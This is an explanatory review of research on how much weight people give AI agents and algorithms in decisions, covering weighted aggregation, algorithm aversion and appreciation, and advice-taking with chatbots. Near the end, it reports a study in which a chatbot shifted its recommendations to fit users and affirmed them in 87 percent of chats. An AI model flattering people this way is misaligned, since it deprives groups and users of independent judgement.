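# How much weight people will give AI agents in group decisions, and whether the findings can set a threshold

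## What it means to give an AI a share of a decision

Companies, public bodies and informal groups now let software take part in decisions that only people used to make. An AI agent is a software system that gives a judgement, casts a vote or acts in a decision; older studies call it an "algorithm" or a "machine". In a hybrid decision, both human and AI judgements count. Somebody has to set the AI's decision weight, which is how much its judgement counts towards the outcome, as a percentage. Psychologists and management researchers ask people what weight they would accept and observe what weight people give in practice. Their findings interest anyone who wants to write a threshold, a fixed limit on the AI's decision weight, into an organisation's rules or a system's design.

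A hiring committee might interview candidates, score them and appoint the one with the highest score. If the firm buys an AI agent that scores the same candidates, the committee can ignore the AI's scores, read them before voting, add them to its own at a reduced weight, or let the AI make the appointment. Each choice gives the AI a different amount of influence over the outcome, but only the reduced weight requires anyone to write down a percentage.

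### How human and AI judgements combine

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) sorts the ways of giving an AI a share of a decision into three structures. It first compares human and AI decision-making on five factors: how specific the search for an answer is, how easily people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision is made, and whether repeating the process gives the same result.

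Under full delegation the AI decides alone. Its weight is 100 percent, although people still choose which decisions to hand over.

In a sequential decision, either the AI or the group works on the problem first and passes its result to the other. For example, an AI may cut 400 applications to a shortlist of ten for a committee to choose from, or the committee may name the finalists and have the AI rank them.

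In an aggregated decision, a human and an AI answer the same question, and a rule such as a weighted average or a majority vote combines their answers. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a pair of surveys of MBA students in south China, likens the AI here to a "member" of the group. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human AI ensembles*, describe aggregation as a division of labour without specialisation, because neither side takes the part of the task it does best. Aggregation can improve accuracy because errors can cancel. If the true value is 100, and the human says 90 and the AI 106, their average of 98 is closer than either answer. If they say 90 and 94, the average of 92 is worse than the AI's answer alone. Aggregation is therefore useful when the two tend to make different mistakes.

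In a sequential decision, the AI is not assigned a percentage of the decision, so its influence is easy to underrate. *Trust and AI weight* describes the sequential structure as one in which the AI assists managers and has no right to decide. That description suits an AI that only advises, but it fits poorly when the AI screens applications, because the ones it rejects never reach the committee, whatever rights the committee has. The AI's effective influence, meaning how much it changes the outcome in practice, can therefore be large even when its formal weight is zero.

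Some arrangements fit more than one of these structures. Suppose one person and an AI judge a yes-or-no case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides. This gives the same results as a majority vote among two people and one AI, because the second person's view couldn't change the outcome once the first two agree. The AI therefore has one of three votes, even if no document says so and the procedure looks like a sequence in which a human always has the last word.

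### When a weight changes the outcome

The arithmetic of aggregation is simple enough to do by hand. A human scores candidate A at 80 and candidate B at 90. An AI agent scores A at 95 and B at 75. Write *w* for the AI's decision weight, so that the human's is 1 − *w*. The combined scores are:

- Candidate A: 80(1 − *w*) + 95*w* = 80 + 15*w*
- Candidate B: 90(1 − *w*) + 75*w* = 90 − 15*w*

The candidates tie at 85 when *w* = 1/3. If the AI has 30 percent of the weight, the human's choice, B, still wins by 85.5 to 84.5. If it has 50 percent, A wins by 87.5 to 82.5. Any AI weight below one third narrows the margin but doesn't change who gets the job.

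The share the AI needs to change the result depends on how strongly each side prefers its candidate. If the human's margin is *h* and the AI's margin in the opposite direction is *a*, the result flips when the AI's share passes *h*/(*h* + *a*). Here the human puts B ahead by 10 points and the AI puts A ahead by 20, so the AI needs more than 10/(10 + 20), or about 33 percent. If the AI had scored the candidates 86 and 84, it would need more than about 83 percent, and if it had scored them 100 and 50, it would need more than about 17 percent.

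At the same nominal weight, an AI that spreads its scores widely has more influence than one that bunches them together. A committee that sets the AI's weight at 30 percent but does not set the scale of its scores may therefore have less control over the AI's influence than it thinks. When the human and the AI prefer the same candidate, the weight does not affect who is appointed.

### Four ways to measure the AI's share

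The most direct way to measure the share people would give an AI is to ask them. *Trust and AI weight* told respondents that their company had introduced an AI agent as a colleague and that the final decision would combine both judgements by weight. It then asked "how much decision-making weight would you expect AI to have", with a slider from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 1. The answer is an accepted share, meaning the decision weight that people say, when asked, an AI may have. The best-known figure in the field, the roughly 30 percent that Haesevoets and colleagues reported for managers in 2021, is also an accepted share.

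Such answers depend on how the respondent interprets the question. People may expect an AI to have more or less weight than they would willingly give it. The example shown with the question may also affect their answers. In *Trust and AI weight*, the example showed a human scoring two candidates 80 and 90, an AI scoring them 90 and 80, and each holding 50 percent of the weight, so the candidates tied at 85. Because the human and the AI each prefer their candidate by 10 points, any AI weight below 50 percent leaves the human's choice in place. A respondent who reasoned from this example could offer the AI 45 percent and still expect the human's choice to win.

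Weight of advice comes from behaviour. A participant makes a first estimate, sees a piece of advice and then makes a final estimate. The researcher computes:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 118 has moved 18 of a possible 40, giving the advice a weight of 0.45. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The measure is standard and long predates research on AI advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled results from 129 independent samples.

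It also has a benchmark that the slider lacks, because the experimenter usually knows the right answer. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier work on human advisers. Someone who hears the estimate of one randomly selected person should generally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5. People move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards the other estimate, which makes them less accurate.

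The formula can give odd results when the advice is close to the first estimate. A participant who says 100, sees 102 and ends at 103 has a weight of 1.5, which makes little sense as a share. Researchers commonly trim such values to the range from 0 to 1, but trimming can create misleading patterns. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display and answered with a mouse. About 26 percent of the weights fell outside the 0 to 1 range. Trimming them produced peaks at 0 and 1 that were absent from the raw data, making it seem that many people had ignored the advice entirely or adopted it entirely.

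An average weight can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether a person is combining their own judgement with the advice. Love and colleagues point out that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from a person who moves three tenths of the way toward the advice every time, or from one who ignores the advice in 70 percent of cases and copies it in the rest.

Delegation means handing an agent a whole decision, or one's whole part in it, and researchers measure it by counting how often people do so. A related measure is how often people pick an algorithm over a human when they must choose one. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people facing this choice across diverse settings split about equally. That split describes a population, so it does not mean that each person would give the algorithm half the weight. A yes-or-no answer also does not show how strong a person's preference is.

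A delegation rate also does not show why people delegate. Fügener et al. (2019), in *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that subjects delegated badly even though they appeared to appreciate the AI's support. The subjects misjudged their own abilities, which made it hard for them to tell which cases to hand over.

The institutional measure of an AI agent's share in a decision is its votes or seats. An agent with one of five equal votes on a board holds 20 percent of the votes. Whoever wrote the rules chose that number, and it may have little to do with what the other members would have accepted. The agent's voting power, which is how often its vote decides the result, can also differ widely from its share of the votes.

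### Why the percentages do not convert

A figure of 30 percent means something different under each of these measures, as the two candidates from the worked example show.

| Measure | What 30 percent means | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted share, applied as a rule | The AI's scores count for 30 percent | B wins, 85.5 to 84.5 |
| Weight of advice | The human moves three tenths of the way to the AI's scores | B wins, 85.5 to 84.5 |
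| Delegation rate | The AI alone decides 30 of 100 identical cases | A wins 30 times, B 70 times |
| Votes | AI agents that prefer A hold 3 of 10 votes | B wins if all seven humans prefer B; A wins if three of them side with the AI agents |

The first two rows agree because the algebra is the same. Rearranging the weight-of-advice formula gives a final estimate of (1 − *w*) times the first estimate plus *w* times the advice, which is the weighted average of an aggregated decision. A weight of advice could therefore be mistaken for the share that people would grant an AI by rule.

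A rule sets the weight *w* before anyone sees the scores, and *w* stays the same even if the human thinks the AI is wrong or the AI becomes less accurate. An advised human chooses the weight after seeing the advice and can drop it to zero on the next case. When Love and colleagues made the machine's recommendations less accurate partway through their experiment, the average weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32, and it recovered only to 0.46 once the original accuracy returned.

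Love and colleagues note that advice studies typically report a mean weight of 0.3, a finding that rests largely on advice from other people. Surveys of managers also produced a figure of about 30 percent for AI, but the match is a coincidence. The advice figure reflects how reluctant people are to move off their first guess, whoever the adviser is, so it does not support a 30 percent rule for AI.

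A stated share may also not predict what people do at all. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reported trust in a machine differed considerably from how they used it, though other studies found the two closely related. Logg and colleagues similarly suggest that people may endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice because they are attached to an intuitive judgement. A manager who sets the slider at 40 percent might change their judgement a lot or hardly at all when they see the AI's score for a real candidate.

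The choice of measure also affects how two common terms apply. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a human, or on oneself, when the algorithm is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation means relying more on the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm. One set of answers can show both. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave nearly perfect advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. This is appreciation, because participants relied more on the algorithm than on other people. It also looks like aversion, because they gave more than half the weight to their own first guesses, which were less accurate on the whole. Weight of advice cannot directly test whether people prefer an algorithm's judgment to their own, because participants cannot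 be their own outside advisers. To test this, Logg and colleagues instead had participants choose whose estimate would determine their pay.

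## Choosing between one's own judgement and an algorithm's

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had used the same method, asking people to choose whose estimate would determine their pay. Their experiments, which made the term algorithm aversion widely known, examined why people keep forecasting for themselves when a formula does better. A meta-analysis they cite, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, found that algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 percent on average. The algorithms in their own five experiments were statistical models built from past data, much simpler than today's AI agents.

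In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted each one's percentile among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. In an unpaid practice stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each, a second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus determined by their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants. The bonus paid $1 for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

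The model was slightly more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for theirs. Using the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own. The model's advantage was much larger in two other experiments, where participants predicted how US states ranked by their number of departing airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's.

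Seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it in all four experiments that varied what participants saw. According to *Algorithm Aversion*, Kluver's short review of the paper, roughly 60 to 70 percent of people who had not seen the model forecast chose it, compared with 20 to 40 percent of those who had. The test statistics in the paper imply that seeing both the model's and the human's forecasts cut the model's share by about 40 percentage points in the first MBA experiment, but by only about 15 in the larger airline experiment. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

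Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Those who did still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could be due to chance.

Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers cite the paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. People who knew nothing about the model's record were mostly willing to rely on it, which is compatible with algorithm appreciation.

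### Why the algorithm's errors cost it more

Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. In all four experiments, seeing the model forecast lowered confidence in it, while seeing the human forecast lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants who had seen the model forecast were about equally confident in both forecasters, yet most chose the human.

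Participants in every condition thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, so the data do not support the explanation that people want perfect forecasts and believe only a human can produce them. But participants greatly overestimated the model. In the larger airline experiment, the control group guessed that it would place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed 6. Participants who saw its results guessed about 15. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because participants who saw only their own results expected to place just 8 states exactly, against 17 in the control group, yet were no more likely to choose the model.

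Beliefs about learning may explain more. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that people who see an algorithm as a fixed rule will take an error as proof that the rule is bad, but expect a person who errs to do better next time. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, but Dietvorst and colleagues collected them only for exploration and did not test whether changing these beliefs would change the choice. Lombrozo also doubts that "aversion" is the right word, since someone can prefer one option without disliking the other.

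Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work in which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti give a different reason for choosing human forecasts. They argue that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, and that human forecasts vary more. If so, people would also choose an erratic human forecaster over a cautious one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2015 results, in which participants thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

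### Letting people adjust the forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. Participants predicted real high school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use its forecasts or their own for 20 students. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

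| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| | Any amount on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |

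In the online experiment, letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by even 2 percentiles raised the share who chose the model by more than 20 percentage points, but raising the limit to 10 percentiles made no detectable difference. Having some control seems to matter more than how much. On average, participants didn't use all the control they had. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3. The experiments did not test a limit of 1 percentile or of 20, so the share might still change outside the range tested.

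These limits imply a rough decision weight for the model. In the laboratory experiment, people who forecast without seeing the model's figures differed from them by about 19 percentiles on average. With a gap that large, a 2-percentile limit lets a person move the result only about a tenth of the way towards their own view, which leaves the model with roughly 90 percent of the weight. In the online experiment, 68 percent of participants accepted a limit that tight, with a bonus of up to 50 cents at stake. They might have given a much lower figure if asked what percentage of the decision the model should have.

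A third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether the arrangement still works after people have seen the model make errors. Participants first made ten forecasts under a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 percent in every group chose to use the model in some way. Among those who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30 percent now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been required to use them unchanged. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no evidence of how badly they might do.

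Limits on adjustment also helped accuracy. In the second round, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average. Those who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. People picked these methods themselves, but participants offered the limited option, whether or not they chose it, also did better than those offered the unlimited one.

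### Whether the reluctance is about algorithms

An additional experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues replaced the algorithm with another person for half the participants. All participants learned that the forecasts they could use, from either a model or a past participant, were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 46 percent of those offered the algorithm's chose to use them, compared with 21 percent of those offered the other person's. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the shares rose to 69 and 41 percent. The increase was about the same for both, and people were more reluctant to rely on a stranger than on the algorithm. Much of the apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision to anyone.

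Economists have measured that reluctance in experiments that involve no algorithm. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately measured how likely participants thought each was to succeed. Participants bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time, but would have done so only 56.4 percent of the time if they had acted on those beliefs to maximize their expected earnings. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

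In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants stated the minimum terms on which they would delegate a decision to another person. They later valued the gambles that resulted from delegating and from keeping control as lotteries with no decision attached. On average, participants gave up control only if delegating was worth about 17 percent more than keeping it. *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people also overpay for control when they stand to lose money. Overconfidence did not explain the result, and participants seemed to know that their choices were costing them money.

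*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) accordingly lists a desire for agency first among the causes. In the first MBA experiment, the expected bonus from relying on one's own forecasts was about 22 percent smaller than from using the model's. That loss is not directly comparable with the premiums above, because some participants believed their own forecasts were better and so did not think they were giving up any money.

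A wish for control can't explain everything in the 2015 results. In the last of those experiments, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so they had no control either way. Watching the model make forecasts still made them less likely to choose it. They did choose the model over a stranger more often than participants in the first experiment chose it over themselves. That is what one would expect if control also matters, although the comparison is between separate experiments. People seem to be generally reluctant to give up a decision, and also less tolerant of an algorithm's visible mistakes than of a person's.

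### Overriding to protect a reputation

Employees who want to appear skilled have a further reason to override an algorithm, even if they know it is more accurate. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who has private information, sees an algorithm's forecast, and must predict which of two outcomes will occur. A highly skilled worker is more accurate than the algorithm and a less skilled one is less accurate, but only the worker knows which type they are. The manager sees both forecasts and the outcome, and the worker wants the manager to think them highly skilled.

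Suppose that less skilled workers are right 60 percent of the time, the algorithm 75 percent and highly skilled workers 90 percent, and that their errors are independent. When a worker's information contradicts the algorithm, a highly skilled worker is right three times in four and should override it, while a less skilled worker is right one time in three and should follow it. But if every worker behaved this way, only highly skilled workers would ever override, so anyone who did would be known to be highly skilled, whether or not the forecast was correct. Less skilled workers would then start overriding too. Weitzner shows that this efficient behaviour can't be sustained, and that there is an equilibrium in which less skilled workers override some of the time. Their forecasts are then less accurate than they could be, although everyone is acting rationally.

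The argument depends on the manager knowing what the algorithm predicted. If the manager saw only the worker's forecast and the outcome, a less skilled worker would do best by copying the algorithm.

Weitzner offers no new data but cites findings that fit the argument. Patients rate doctors lower when the doctors use computerised recommendations, and 90 percent of judges in one study of bail decisions did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Weitzner acknowledges that the judges may simply have made mistakes. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, notes that company forecasters can also use adjustments to signal competence, especially where nobody checks afterwards whether the adjustments helped. Concern for reputation probably doesn't explain the results of the online experiments, whose participants had no manager to impress, but it could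 make resistance to algorithms stronger in workplaces than those experiments suggest.

### Explaining the algorithm

Another proposed remedy is to show people how the algorithm works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this together with adjustment in a preregistered study. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Half the conditions included charts showing how each factor, such as temperature, changed the model's prediction.

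The effect of adjustment also appeared in this new task. When people could change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose it, compared with 51.1 percent when they could change nothing. The charts made little difference, with 63.9 percent choosing the model when they saw charts and 60.2 percent when they did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose. They were told the model's average error but did not watch it make mistakes before choosing, so the study does not show whether an explanation would preserve trust after people see the model make errors.

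Explanations may still improve what people do with an algorithm once they are using it. Feddersen gave online participants sales forecasts based on Walmart data and let them make changes. Showing how each forecast broke down into a trend, weekly and yearly cycles and special events reduced harmful adjustments. Letting participants adjust those components separately gave them more control but led to the worst adjustments. Participants were most satisfied with the version that had no explanation.

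A tight limit on adjustments is also not always wise. In the maths-test experiments, participants had no information that the model lacked, so large changes were usually mistakes. But company forecasters sometimes know about a supply shortage or planned promotion missing from the data. Feddersen cites research at a British healthcare company in which large adjustments improved forecasts more often than small ones. A 2-percentile limit would have been enough to make most people in the online experiment accept the algorithm, but a similarly tight limit at a company like that one would block the corrections most likely to help.

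## How far people move towards an algorithm's advice

People who choose between their own forecast and a model's must take one or the other, but someone who hears an AI's judgement can also move part of the way towards it. Logg and colleagues used weight of advice to test whether people move further when they think an algorithm produced the advice. Everyone who answered the same question saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true in the first three experiments, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

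| Task | People | Weight under the algorithm label | Weight under the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's rank in the pop chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every task, participants gave the advice between 0.12 and 0.16 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the man's real weight. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved towards the advice by the average amount would finish at 152 pounds with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label.

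Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 academic researchers, recruited through a professional society's mailing list and personal requests, and asked them to predict the result. More accurate predictions earned a better chance of a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers expected the opposite result, with human advice getting 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

People who prefer an algorithm's advice may still use too little of it. In a follow-up, 671 participants knew that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved halfway towards the person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the algorithm's (a weight of 1). They gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, falling short by 0.26 for the person and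 0.66 for the algorithm.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. In an experiment with 403 people, which reused the airline-passenger task of Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, but participants trusted their own estimate more than another participant's. They chose before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state in question, so they weren't defending an earlier answer.

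Professional experience made a larger difference. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people from an online labour marketplace. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30 percent common in advice studies. They seem to have resisted advice in general, and Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding that experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

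The professionals' resistance made them less accurate than the lay participants when the advice came from the algorithm. With human advice, the two groups did about equally well. This comparison rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12 percent chance to an event that happened. Still, members of an investment board or a hiring committee are probably more like the professionals than the online volunteers, so weights measured in lay samples may overstate how far an AI adviser would move them.

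### Why appreciation and aversion can both hold

Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, whereas participants in the aversion experiments mostly chose between an algorithm and their own judgement. In that choice, overconfidence in one's own judgement can look like distrust of algorithms. Overconfidence can't explain the whole difference in results, since two thirds of Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even to themselves.

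Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also affects how much weight people give its advice. Nobody in Logg's experiments saw the algorithm's record, whereas the reluctance in the aversion experiments appeared mainly among people who had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues argue that many real decisions offer no such feedback. A firm that hires one candidate, for example, never learns how the others would have done. But people who work with an AI agent that forecasts sales every week will see its mistakes, so the weight they give its advice on the first day may not predict the weight they give it a few months later.

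How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, where opinion or intuition counts, than for tasks that seem objective, where the answer depends on measurable facts. Their evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, the same researchers explain that people think humans and machines share logic but not emotions, so people expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with feeling.

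How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is presented. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the paper, describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm. The other added that, according to studies, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date, and it attracted more clicks. A click shows interest, not reliance, but the result suggests that an organisation could raise the weight people give an AI by describing the decision differently, without improving the AI.

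Participants in Logg's dating task gave the algorithm more weight even when they predicted attraction, which seems to contradict this. But they were predicting a stranger's ratings, and their human advisers were 48 other strangers. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Friends know a person's taste better than 48 strangers do, so the human alternative was much weaker in the dating task.

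### The weight people give any adviser

A weight of 0.35 or 0.45 for an algorithm is hard to interpret without knowing how much weight people give advisers in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found an average of 0.39 across experiments with 17,296 participants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The true average may be a little lower, because statistical checks suggested that some studies with low weights were never published. The definition of advice also included advice from algorithms, so the average is not purely a measure of trust in people.

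The description of the adviser was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. People moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37 percent towards those with a neutral description and 48 percent towards those who sounded expert. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. Results from individual samples ranged from 16 percent in one experiment on estimating distances to 71 percent in one on buying a car.

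In Logg's table, the weights for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm range from 0.37 to 0.50, roughly between those for a neutral human adviser and those for an expert. So if people give an AI's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.40, they are treating it about the same as an ordinary human adviser's, and the weight alone isn't evidence that they distrust machines. To show that people discount AI in particular, a study has to present the same advice under a human label and find that people give it more weight.

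An average like this can hide different habits, as Love and colleagues warned. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments, distinguishing people who ignored the advice, adopted it completely or settled somewhere in between. Compromise was the most common response overall, and complete adoption was fairly rare. In some experiments, though, people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

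### Pooled results on human and AI preference

Meta-analyses of aversion and appreciation usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the results below, positive values mean people favoured AI and negative values mean they favoured humans.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. As MIT Sloan explains, coders rated how capable people think AI is in each setting and how much the task needs tailoring to an individual. People favoured AI, with a *d* of 0.27, when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no tailoring, as in predicting a product's sales. Otherwise they favoured humans, with a *d* of −0.50. The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* breaks the results down further, here without eight outliers:

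| Perceived AI capability | Need for tailoring | Average *d* | Range expected for 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Even in the most favourable setting, a new study could easily find mild aversion. The supplement also complicates the distinction that Castelo and colleagues draw, because sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were did not predict when people would favour AI. Analytical and objective are not quite the same thing, but the result suggests that people prefer a machine for a task that relies on logic only if they also think the machine is better at it.

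These effects can be converted very roughly into weight of advice using the standard deviation of weights in Logg's photograph task, which was about 0.36. A *d* of 0.27 would then add about 0.10 to an AI's weight relative to a human adviser's, and a *d* of −0.50 would subtract about 0.18. The conversion is only a guide to scale, because the pooled studies include many outcomes other than weight of advice, and people favoured AI more strongly in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

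On average, consumers slightly prefer humans to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mean *d* of −0.21 across 440 effects from 76,142 people, but they argue that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) pooled 46 experiments and also found a preference for humans. People often had neutral opinions of the AI but still did not choose it.

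### Language models as advisers

The articles behind *AI aversion or appreciation?* date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), an early chatbot experiment, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". The students gave the advice about the same weight under either label. They gave more weight to advice on unfamiliar topics, but whether the advice was correct made no significant difference.

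How much people rely on an AI's advice depends on which human adviser it is compared with. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much a language model had generated. They relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on that of fellow students. Comparisons with linguistic experts gave mixed results, and in a 2025 repeat students relied more on the experts than on ChatGPT. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* also reports that 1,502 US adults in a survey experiment trusted health advice from a registered nurse more than advice from an AI nurse or ChatGPT, although how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it.

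Outside such controlled tasks, people often say that they follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent reported following its advice. This does not mean that they gave the advice a weight of 0.75, because someone who already planned to change jobs, and whose chatbot approved, would have followed the advice without changing their plans.

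*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 572 participants, some of whom decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, while others acted as advisers. Before deciding, some people chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with another participant and some received no advice. People rated the chatbot as much more rational than the human advisers (*d* = 0.98) and more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92). Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice.

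The AI adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of chats, while human advisers did so in 47 percent. An AI agent that agrees with its colleagues in this way adds little to a group's decision, even if they rate it highly.

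People may have given the advice some weight even if the donation results don't show it. If they would have given £30.40 without advice, and moved a third of the way towards the AI's average suggestion, donations would have risen by only about £2, which is less than the margin of error of about £4 on each group's average. A study would test influence better if the adviser's suggestion were much further from people's own plans.

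People may also consult more than one AI, or none. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 69 participants made forecasts for a city's services, with advice that appeared to come from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first judgement and gave about two thirds to the two AIs together. A 35 percent cap on each AI would have allowed that combined weight. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants did not try and others tried without success. If people consult an AI in 60 percent of cases and give it a weight of 0.4 when they do, its average weight across all cases is 0.24.

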